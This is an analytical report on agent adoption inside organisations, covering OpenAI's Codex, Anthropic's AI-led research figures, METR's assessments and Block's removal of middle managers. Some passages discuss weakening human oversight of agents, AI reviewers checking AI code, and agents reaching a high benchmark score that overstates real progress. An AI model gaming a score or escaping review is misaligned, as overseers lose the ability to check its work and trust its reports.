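In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed managers at companies that ranked highly in Fortune's survey for their use of agents, and several described difficulties. These companies are unusually keen adopters, and two of them, Salesforce and Adobe, also sell agents, so their accounts of success need some scepticism, though they had less reason to invent the problems.

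Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said the count "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company began to look at whole business processes instead. Salesforce similarly went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Neither Basile nor Andy White, who oversees Salesforce's use of its own products, knew how many of their company's workflows now involved agents. This suggests that executives who answer surveys about agents may often be guessing.

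The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose its first uses more narrowly. Its managers looked for frequent work that took a lot of manual effort and relied on data that agents could handle well. They picked about ten areas, including sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Over six months Freeport-McMoRan used agents to process about $500 million of invoices, but only for one product line, and invoicing is fairly easy to separate from the rest of the business. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other product lines.

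A company also has to give an agent knowledge that its employees have never written down. Robbes and colleagues describe an earlier study of 19 software developers, in which the main obstacle was that the agent lacked this kind of knowledge about the project. Developers did better when they supplied it, and when they divided up a task instead of handing over all of it. Many projects now contain files for agents that explain how the code fits together and which conventions to follow. Programmers are used to writing such things down. To do the same, an accounts department would have to record which customers always pay late but never default, and whom to ask before sending them a warning. The people who write these instructions may gain influence, like others who configure agents.

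About 20 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including token charges, had limited their use of AI. A chatbot subscription has a predictable price, but an agent that works on a task for hours can use many tokens. Someone then has to decide which work is worth the money, which gives finance departments a say they didn't have when employees used free chatbots.

Firms have also struggled to turn their employees' productivity gains into profit. In the McKinsey survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. Part of the difference could be that respondents overestimate their productivity gains. Robbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers using an AI tool from early 2025 believed they were working faster but were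 19 per cent slower. Agents have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time these tools save.

Organisations may not benefit from the time their workers save with AI. In the Census Bureau's survey of workers, a quarter of those who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had saved them less than an hour, and 31 per cent said one to two hours. If 100 employees each save an hour and a half a week, the firm gains 150 hours, or almost four full-time jobs. But each employee saves too little time to take on a new task, and may use it to work more carefully or go home on time. To turn the saved hours into lower costs or more output, managers have to redistribute the work. McKinsey found that the 6 per cent of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI differed from the others partly because their organisations had redesigned how work was done.

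Managers expect much more reorganisation than they have carried out. Lazzaro cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74 per cent of leaders expected to redesign nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, but only 16 per cent said they were prepared. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but only about half that share now report that it did.

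### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected this kind of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. They argue that progress in the laboratory can be very fast, but the last stage can only go as fast as people change their habits, organisations change their procedures and governments change their rules. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Like David, they point out that factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors.

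By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. Only about 20 per cent had adopted personal computers three years after the first popular models. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed that these figures showed generative AI spreading faster than earlier technologies. They said many people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also argued that the two rates weren't comparable because a computer cost far more than a chatbot.

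Their point about price doesn't help their case much. Low prices may explain why AI spread quickly, but they didn't slow its spread, and most organisations can still try a new AI product cheaply. Their point about light use is much stronger, and several later results support it. Executives were using AI for an hour and a half a week in early 2026, most firms used it in three functions or fewer, and few reported any effect on jobs. If the share of American workers who use generative AI every day keeps growing by about a third a year, it will reach half around five years after late 2025.

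But light use may not last. The sevenfold growth at OpenAI's enterprise customers took nine months, and about half of it came from organisations already using the product. The simultaneous rise among old and new customers suggests that use had been limited more by the product's quality than by a need for each organisation to go through a slow reorganisation first. That would apply mainly to individual tasks, though, because an employee can use a better chatbot to write more of her reports without asking anyone to change a procedure.

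Coding agents are harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. They left traces in more than a fifth of the GitHub projects within about a year of becoming widely used. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology can answer that programming is an unusually easy case, because code is already text, programmers can test it and undo bad changes, and a project can adopt an agent without waiting for a regulator. Those are good reasons to expect other work to follow more slowly, but not to expect it to take decades. On the rough calculation above, general AI use among American firms would go from 10 to 90 per cent in about nine years, whereas electric motors took about thirty. This comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because the figures for motors measure the share of factory power they supplied, while the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user if it uses AI once in two weeks.

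The flat figure for smaller organisations in the McKinsey survey is a different problem for the theory. If slow procedures and layers of approval were the main obstacle, smaller organisations should be scaling agents sooner than large ones, because they usually have fewer of both, but they are falling behind. Large organisations may have more people who can choose suitable work, connect an agent to the company's data and check what it does, and they can spread the cost over more employees. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that organisations need time to adapt, but the shortage would then be of people with the skills to make the changes. Those people would gain influence wherever they were scarce, as the early computer users at the federal agency may have done.

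## AI companies as users of their own agents

Most organisations that adopt agents first have to find skilled staff, agree a budget and connect the agents to company data. OpenAI and Anthropic build agents themselves, so they face fewer of these obstacles, and both now use agents well beyond their engineering teams. Their experience gives an early look at how fast, deep adoption affects influence inside an organisation. But most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which sell these agents and benefit from reports of success.

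### How Codex spread through OpenAI

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's records to compare people with personal accounts, users at other organisations, and OpenAI's staff. They measured how many people in each group used the company's agent, Codex, and how much of the group's output across Codex and ChatGPT came from Codex.

| June 2026 | Personal accounts | Other organisations | OpenAI staff |
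|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran several agents at once | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Codex users who used shared or saved instructions | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

At other organisations, about a sixth of users used Codex, but it produced nearly two thirds of the total output. The average Codex user got about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average user overall got from ChatGPT. Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all engineers' tokens, but only 26.8 per cent of the average engineer's tokens, mainly because many engineers didn't use it. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6 and 1.9 per cent.

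In December 2025 most departments at OpenAI still relied mainly on ChatGPT, but by the end of April 2026 Codex was dominant across the company. Engineers switched first, and by January they had shifted more than half of their AI use to Codex, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose gradually to about 20 per cent by early April, then jumped to about 75 per cent within a month.

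On the logistic curve, a rise from 20 to 75 per cent in a month is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 90 per cent in under eight weeks. American firms would take about nine years to make the same 10 to 90 per cent rise at their recent pace of AI adoption. The comparison favours OpenAI, because its lawyers and recruiters were switching from one of the company's products to another, whereas many of those firms had never used AI.

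Johnston and colleagues think conditions inside OpenAI explain much of the speed of adoption. Staff know the models well and can use them without limit. Managers supported the change, the company ran training sessions and collected regular feedback, and employees shared what worked. Many employees also do work closely related to the systems OpenAI is building. The researchers argue that if only model quality mattered, people would use Codex in much the same way wherever they had access to it.

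That argument depends on staff and customers having the same models. If OpenAI's employees could use new versions before release, as Anthropic's can, part of the gap would come from staff having a better product. The study also covers only OpenAI's products, and OpenAI employs or pays all six authors.

The 99.8 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because people sometimes use Codex as a chatbot. Across all users, only 60.3 per cent of exchanges with Codex involved a tool, compared with 21.9 per cent for ChatGPT. Token counts can grow much faster than useful work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly token output rose 13-fold for the median member of OpenAI's legal staff and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. It is very unlikely that the researcher's discoveries or influence over OpenAI's decisions grew as much.

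### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. An amended filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission puts the share at over 90 per cent for September 2026, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). According to the filing, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had earlier reported that the typical engineer contributed 8 times as much in the second quarter.

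The two figures in the filing are somewhat hard to reconcile. If engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent of it, people would still be writing 4.5 times as much as before. Claude's share would have to be about 98 per cent for people to be writing no more than they did in 2024. Its share may well be that high, since the filing's figure is "over 90 per cent", or the two figures may count code differently.

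Anthropic accepts that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that its earlier figure of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

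METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up was much smaller than the rise in each engineer's code output, which was more than 40-fold.

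The gap is plausible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half her week coding and the other half choosing and interpreting experiments, and every project needs equal time on both. If an agent makes coding instant, she can spend the whole week on experiments and finish twice as many projects, but no more than that, however much code the agent writes. Kwa, who works at METR, uses this kind of model to discuss Anthropic's code figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

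Extra code can still be useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would otherwise have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not replace work that Anthropic considered urgent.

Anthropic's other measure comes closer to measuring influence. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work in which it leads. AI leads when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Claude leads under human supervision,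 so people can still stop or overrule it. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, Anthropic is trying to estimate how often Claude has real authority while employees keep formal authority.

The estimate deserves more caution than the code count because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A rater has to judge which decisions in a project mattered, and whether the person or Claude made them. An employee who rejects two plans and accepts the third has shaped the result, even if Claude wrote all three. The figure also doesn't show whether the 26 per cent included the most important work. According to Globaia, METR found that the gains came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic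 will publish its measures regularly. If Anthropic keeps the same method, the trend should be more informative than the first figure.

OpenAI's agents have uneven abilities too. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. An agent that handles most routine checks but few of the hardest problems can produce a lot of output while the staff who solve those problems remain hard to replace.

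### What staff do once agents carry out the work

At Anthropic, new employees used to start with tasks specified by someone else, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they were given a goal and chose the method themselves, and the most senior staff decided which problems were worth working on. Agents have been taking over this work, starting with the most junior tasks. Claude can match or outperform skilled researchers in well-defined experiments, and in engineering it can often find the method itself, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals.

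One experiment shows how much setting the task can matter. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents had scored well without fully solving the underlying problem. Whoever picks the target therefore has a lot of influence, and needs to notice when a high score overstates the progress made.

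Agents are also getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which an employee had gone down an unhelpful path, and showed models the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the employee had proposed the better next step. Anthropic's best model proposed the better step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the employee had made a poor decision, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general, but it does suggest that researchers could learn something by asking it for a second opinion.

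Staff who set tasks well are increasingly limited by how many agents they can manage. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents working at once at some point. On 11 June, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours, but the heaviest 1 per cent of users had recently run theirs for a combined 71 hours or more, approximately, in a single day, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. If several people want that much, whoever allocates the budget partly decides whose ideas the company tests.

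Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Hiring managers put more weight on independence and judgement, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. This fits the knowledge-hierarchy model, which predicts that autonomous agents will take over routine work and push people towards harder problems. The change also means that fewer people get the early practice that taught today's senior staff to recognise a good result.

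Employees may also influence one another less. One told Anthropic that work used to depend on small favours, such as getting a colleague's script to run, and that each created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude provides this help faster and without creating a debt. At the federal agency, the early computer users may have gained influence because colleagues came to them with questions. Where colleagues ask an agent instead, the first person to master it gains fewer contacts.

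### Who decides when nobody can read everything

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. An employee who spent four hours of a 40-hour week reading would cover a fifth of her agents' output, or a tenth if that output doubled. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who is informed about so few proposals mostly approves whatever her subordinate prefers, even though she keeps her formal authority.

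This example is too pessimistic if she reads the right fifth. A lawyer can check the unusual clauses in a contract and skip the standard ones, and a programmer can rely on automatic tests. Wilmers and colleagues found employees doing more "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what their agents are doing. But someone has to decide which outputs a person should see, and if a tool shows a manager only ten decisions out of a thousand, its designer has chosen which ones she won't look at.

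Anthropic also uses Claude to automatically check each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. In a test on old changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. The checks at the time had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. However, people wrote much of that older code, so the test is weaker evidence of whether Claude can find its own mistakes. A reviewer and a writer based on similar models might overlook the same problems.

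Anthropic's staff correct Claude less than they used to. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate in coding sessions reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Employees may have made fewer corrections because the work was better, or partly because they were checking less of it. Aghion and Tirole identified the same problem with counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could have experts re-examine a random sample of accepted work and see whether missed errors were falling too.

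Careful review also depends on skills that people may be losing. In an earlier Anthropic study, some employees worried that they were getting less practice in the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These comments show how someone can approve every step of a project and still lose track of it, though as individual comments they don't show how common the problem is.

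If employees can't read everything, they can influence more of the work by writing instructions in advance. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring task as a "skill" and share them with colleagues. A skill might contain a team's rules for charts or the steps for a monthly report. Suppose a lawyer writes one for supplier contracts that tells agents to accept any liability limit below $1 million. If 50 colleagues use it, she gains authority without a promotion, because she has decided which limits to accept in hundreds of contracts. A colleague who reviews one contract at a time may never question the $1 million threshold.

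The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 per cent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 per cent on 11 June. Johnston and colleagues recorded who used skills, but not who wrote them or who could change them. Some came with the product or from OpenAI's catalogue, so OpenAI writes part of the instructions that its customers' agents follow. Others came from users and their organisations. A company that wanted to know who had gained influence could start by finding out who wrote its ten most popular skills.

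METR has also tested the systems that both companies use to monitor their internal agents.

### Whether early use gives AI companies an advantage over everyone else

AI companies can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. Anthropic's charts show that its staff had Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, for a period before its release. In the March poll, research staff reported how much more they produced with it. Anthropic says the length of task that models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. A company that starts using each model three months before its customers could therefore delegate tasks about 1.7 times as long as its customers can. Using the agents to build the next model might also help the company finish it sooner.

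The advantage over rivals depends on how far behind they are. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If Anthropic and OpenAI both speed up, neither necessarily gains on the other, but both gain on companies that must wait for a public release. Anthropic evidently thinks knowledge of its methods is valuable too. It removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was taking out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

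An AI company has both a head start on its customers and more experience with agents. Its staff are the first to learn which jobs agents can do and how to check the work, and the company can build those lessons into the product as preinstalled skills and default settings. A customer that starts a year later may get good instructions without having to work them out, but those instructions will reflect how an AI company works. A hospital or a bank may have good reasons to do things differently, and it will need people who understand the defaults to change them.

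Regulators have a different problem, because they depend on the companies for much of what they know. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research much faster, but less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, though the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a legislator who read it could not tell how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

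That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and uses METR's report to argue that the company already has. Anthropic set the threshold, holds most of the data and judges whether the threshold has been crossed. A government may have formal authority to intervene, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms it is a poorly informed superior. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows, and its regular measurements should help, although it chooses what to measure.

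Faster research also leaves less time to respond. If a law takes two years to pass and AI development has doubled in speed, the technology changes as much in that time as it previously would have in four years.

The strongest reason to expect a smaller advantage is that research needs more than labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software, S, depends on research labour L, whether human or AI, and on the computing power C available for experiments:

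S ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If agents quadruple research labour and computing power stays the same, progress is only about 2.1 times as fast, because the company has more ideas than it can test. If it also quadruples its computing power, progress becomes four times as fast, but it has to buy the chips and electricity. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to do this, and that accounting for the extra computing power lowers AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up from METR's 80 per cent to under half. That share depends partly on how one assigns credit, because on his own account the faster research makes the extra computing power worth buying. His argument suggests that money and access to chips, as well as early adoption, affect who gains influence.

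*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. This evidence covers one company in late 2026, and most of the supporting detail is secret. A limit may also have little effect until other parts of the work speed up, as happened with human review when agents began to write most of the code. OpenAI expects many potential bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest. It also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

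Other limits are outside the companies' control. A better model changes little in a hospital until the hospital connects it to patient records and decides who is responsible for its errors. In June 2026, almost all of OpenAI's staff had adopted Codex, but more than four fifths of ChatGPT and Codex users at other organisations had not used it in the previous four weeks. Early adoption may therefore give AI companies a large lead in knowledge and in building new models well before it gives them much influence over how other institutions work. Unlike customers, governments can require AI companies to disclose what they know.

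## Block and AI start-ups: organisations with fewer managers

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed what their staff do, but both still have managers. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, argues that AI can take over coordination from middle managers. In February 2026 he cut Block's staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000, but there is little evidence so far that AI has taken over the managers' work. Start-ups built around AI employ fewer managers than similar firms, although this may be because of what they sell rather than how they use agents.

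### Why Block cut its staff

Block owns Square, which handles card payments for small businesses, and Cash App, which people use to send, save and borrow money. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023 (Baller Alert, *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*). Jack Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its business. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024. Later that year, *Jack Dorsey's Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal* (Hays, 2024) reported plans for more cuts, and Block cut another 931 jobs in March 2025. In early February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10 per cent of the remaining staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews.

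Less than three weeks later, Dorsey announced that Block would lay off more than 4,000 people. He attributed the cuts to AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, as Angelo reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (2026). Block's gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of its services) had risen 24 per cent in a year, to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Its shares rose by nearly 18 per cent the day after the announcement.

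Dorsey also said the cuts were partly a reaction to over-hiring during the pandemic. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* reports that he blamed the over-hiring on a company structure split between Square and Cash App. If both halves had their own lawyers and designers, for example, Block could have merged those teams and cut jobs without any AI. Angelo cites a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs that chief executives attributed to AI resulted from earlier over-hiring. Chief executives have a reason to prefer the AI explanation, because it makes correcting a mistake look like progress.

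But over-hiring may not explain all of the cuts. Dorsey's new target was more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, which he said was four times the pre-pandemic level, so the earlier level was about $0.5 million. At its late-2025 rate, Block was already making about $1.1 million per employee before the February cuts. By Dorsey's own measure, it was therefore leaner than before the pandemic when he cut another 40 per cent. The measure is crude, though, because it rises with inflation and with growth in businesses such as lending, which may need few extra staff.

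### The plan to replace middle managers

On 31 March, Dorsey published an essay with Roelof Botha. Payments Dive describes Botha as Block's lead independent director and a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Block years ago. Because Dorsey chairs the board, Botha was the director best placed to question the plan on behalf of shareholders, but he had helped write the case for it.

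Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, argue that companies have layers of managers because one leader can manage only three to eight people. They trace the pattern to the Roman army, which grouped soldiers in eights, eighties and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Each layer passed information up and orders down, and adding layers slowed this. A company of 6,000 where every manager has eight direct reports has about 750 managers, and some employees are five levels below the chief executive. With 50 direct reports each, there would be about 120 managers and three levels. Meta's AI team already has about 50 employees per manager, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026).

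Companies such as Zappos and Valve have tried to do without hierarchy before. Dorsey and Botha think these attempts disappointed because nothing else could carry the information that managers carried. They believe AI can now do this, at least at Block, where people work remotely and leave a written record of almost everything they do. Their proposed system has four parts.

| Part | What it would do |
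|---|---|
| Capabilities | Provide basic services such as payments, lending and payroll |
| World models | Keep an up-to-date picture of the company's own work, and another of its customers |
| Intelligence layer | Combine the basic services into an offer for a particular customer |
| Interfaces | Deliver the offer through products such as Square and Cash App |

In their main example, a restaurant is about to run short of cash before a seasonal dip that matches an earlier pattern in the customer model. The intelligence layer assembles a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments to suit the restaurant and offers it before the owner has thought of borrowing. No product manager decided to create that loan. If the system can't assemble an offer because Block lacks a service, the missing service goes on the list of things to build next.

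The essay's plan has three roles and no permanent layer of middle managers. Individual contributors would build and run one part of the system and decide for themselves how to do it. A "directly responsible individual" would take charge of a problem that affects several teams, such as why a certain kind of merchant is leaving. This assignment might last 90 days, and the person in charge could take people from any team needed. Player-coaches would help colleagues develop while still doing technical work of their own.

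*Do AI-Native Biotechs Need Departments?* (2026) offers limited support for a design like Block's. It compared AI systems built around a shared model of a drug company with others that copied human departments. The shared-model systems did better at first on deals, drug approvals and revenue, but their advantage narrowed against stronger competitors and neutral judges. The paper concluded that departments were still useful for human governance. It compared designs for AI systems rather than working companies, so it can't show whether Block's staff would coordinate better without managers.

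### What Block had done by December 2026

Dorsey and Botha wrote that Block was in the "early stages" and that parts of the plan would probably break before they worked. Block took one visible step on 21 July, when it released Buzz, a workspace that employees share with AI agents. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that agents join as members and that Buzz logs every action under the agent's own identity. These logs could provide data for a model of the company's work, but Buzz is still far from a system that can decide which team should help which.

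In August Dorsey, who has the most at stake in Block's reorganisation, said that the company was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy it (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In October Amrita Ahuja, who runs both finance and operations at Block, predicted that companies would start to put agents on their organisation charts, and said she had heard of a couple that already did (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

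The financial results are firmer evidence, but they show little about the effects of having fewer managers. In the third quarter of 2026, Block's gross profit was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 24 per cent just before the cuts. The company had kept growing after losing two fifths of its staff, but no faster than before. Adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some unusual costs, rose 92 per cent to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this rise almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew 40 per cent to $19 billion.

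Lower staff costs probably helped more than that suggests. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or about $200 million to $225 million a quarter. That would be around half of the roughly $440 million increase in adjusted operating income. But dismissing 4,000 people saves their pay whether AI, managers or nobody coordinates the remaining staff. Any harm from the cuts could also take longer than two quarters to appear, especially in a growing loan business.

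On 4 November Block told more employees that they would lose their jobs. Baller Alert, citing an internal message seen by Business Insider, reports that the affected teams include customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. The message mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks", but not AI specifically, and Block has not disclosed how many people will leave. In February, Dorsey had argued for a single deep cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Some of the new cuts fell on people who deal with customers, although the essay had said people would matter most at the edge of the company.

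Few published accounts describe how employees experienced the change. Fortune (2026) reported that one employee joined Block to build AI and lost her job within weeks. This is one case, but it suggests that the people hiring for AI work either did not know what was coming or could not change it.

### What managers do besides passing on information

Dorsey and Botha describe the traditional manager mainly as someone who relays information, but the history they recount includes a counterexample. The Prussian army created a class of staff officers who did more than pass on messages. They planned operations and, in the words of the reformer Scharnhorst, were there to "support incompetent Generals".

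The essay reassigns some of this work to player-coaches, who would train people, and to directly responsible individuals, who would set priorities. It does not explain who would set pay, hear complaints or tell the chief executive that he is wrong. A middle manager who thinks a new loan product will harm customers usually has a regular meeting in which to say so, and enough standing for a superior to listen. One of 6,000 employees can post the same objection in a shared workspace, but someone senior has to notice it. The employee may not post it if she knows that the system records everything. A manager can also protect a member of staff informally, for instance by giving him easier work for a month while his child is ill, without leaving a record that a world model could use.

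Managers can use these powers to bury a good idea or hide bad news as easily as to stop a bad order. Munis reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained of well-intentioned middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything". Staff may well be better off without such a manager, but those who relied on a good one will lose more than a source of information.

How many managers a company can remove depends on how much of their work needs a person. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models this by letting AI reduce routine coordination while some decisions, such as whether to run a contested news story, still take up a manager's time. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends five on each subordinate, so she can manage eight people. If AI removes four routine hours per subordinate, she can manage 40. If only three of the hours are routine, she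 can manage 20, and the company needs twice as many managers. The paper assumes how much time managers must still spend on each subordinate rather than measuring it, and nobody yet knows what that time is in real firms.

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, if a firm removes management layers but keeps the same capacity to carry out work, its remaining managers must supervise more people on average. The pressure to replace people with AI can be greatest at the middle levels. Wider teams leave less time for training. In a 40-hour week, a manager with eight subordinates could give each up to five hours, while one with 50 could give each 48 minutes. A player-coach who spends half the week on technical work has half as much time for each person. If nobody teaches junior staff to run a team, the company will have fewer people ready to replace its current leaders.

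### Who would gain influence at Block

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a front-line employee gets his way only when he is informed and his superior, here Dorsey, is not. If the employee is informed half the time and Dorsey a tenth of the time, the employee gets his way in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of cases. If a world model then informs each of them nine tenths of the time, that falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent. Giving everyone the same information can therefore move influence to the top, because the superior also has the right to decide.

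Dorsey can't look into everything, though, and he will know as little about most daily decisions as any other chief executive. Front-line staff could gain a good deal on those decisions, because they would no longer have to wait for a manager's permission and would see what other teams were doing. The knowledge hierarchy also predicts this gain. But it is less secure than a manager's position was, because Dorsey can take back any decision that interests him, and the staff have nobody senior to argue for them.

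The people who design the system could gain even more. Suppose two directly responsible individuals want the same four lending engineers. Under the essay's proposal, each has full authority to take the people they need. Previously the head of lending would have chosen between them. If the system instead ranks the two problems by expected profit, whoever chose profit as the measure has effectively made the decision, perhaps without knowing about the dispute. The designers would also decide what counts as success with customers. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world", but repayment records don't show whether a restaurant owner was grateful for a loan or could not find a cheaper one.

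If Block built the intelligence layer on a commercial AI model, the outside supplier would also have some influence, because the supplier's training limits what the model will recommend, as Park found. But Block would still choose the data, the goals and the services on offer, and it could change supplier. Dorsey would probably gain the most influence over any question he takes up, and the designers would probably gain the most over the many he doesn't.

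### What start-ups built around AI look like

Unlike Block, which had to dismantle an existing organisation, start-ups can leave managers out from the beginning. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and period. Their main sample came from the winter 2020 to autumn 2024 intakes of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. According to Antoine Buteau's detailed summary of the paper, 990 of these start-ups had labelled themselves AI companies and 1,901 had not. Kim and Koning matched 2,233 of the 2,891 to staff records from January 2025. They also studied a wider group of American start-ups with venture capital, using a statistical model to estimate from company descriptions which were AI firms.

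| | AI-native start-ups compared with similar start-ups |
|---|---|
| Employees | 25% fewer |
| Managers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Senior workers' share of staff | About 20% higher |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Levels of seniority | Half a level fewer |

The percentages for shares are relative. If a conventional start-up has 100 employees, 20 of them managers, the equivalent AI-native firm has 75 employees, about 13 of them managers. The AI-native firm still has managers, but each is responsible for roughly six employees rather than five.

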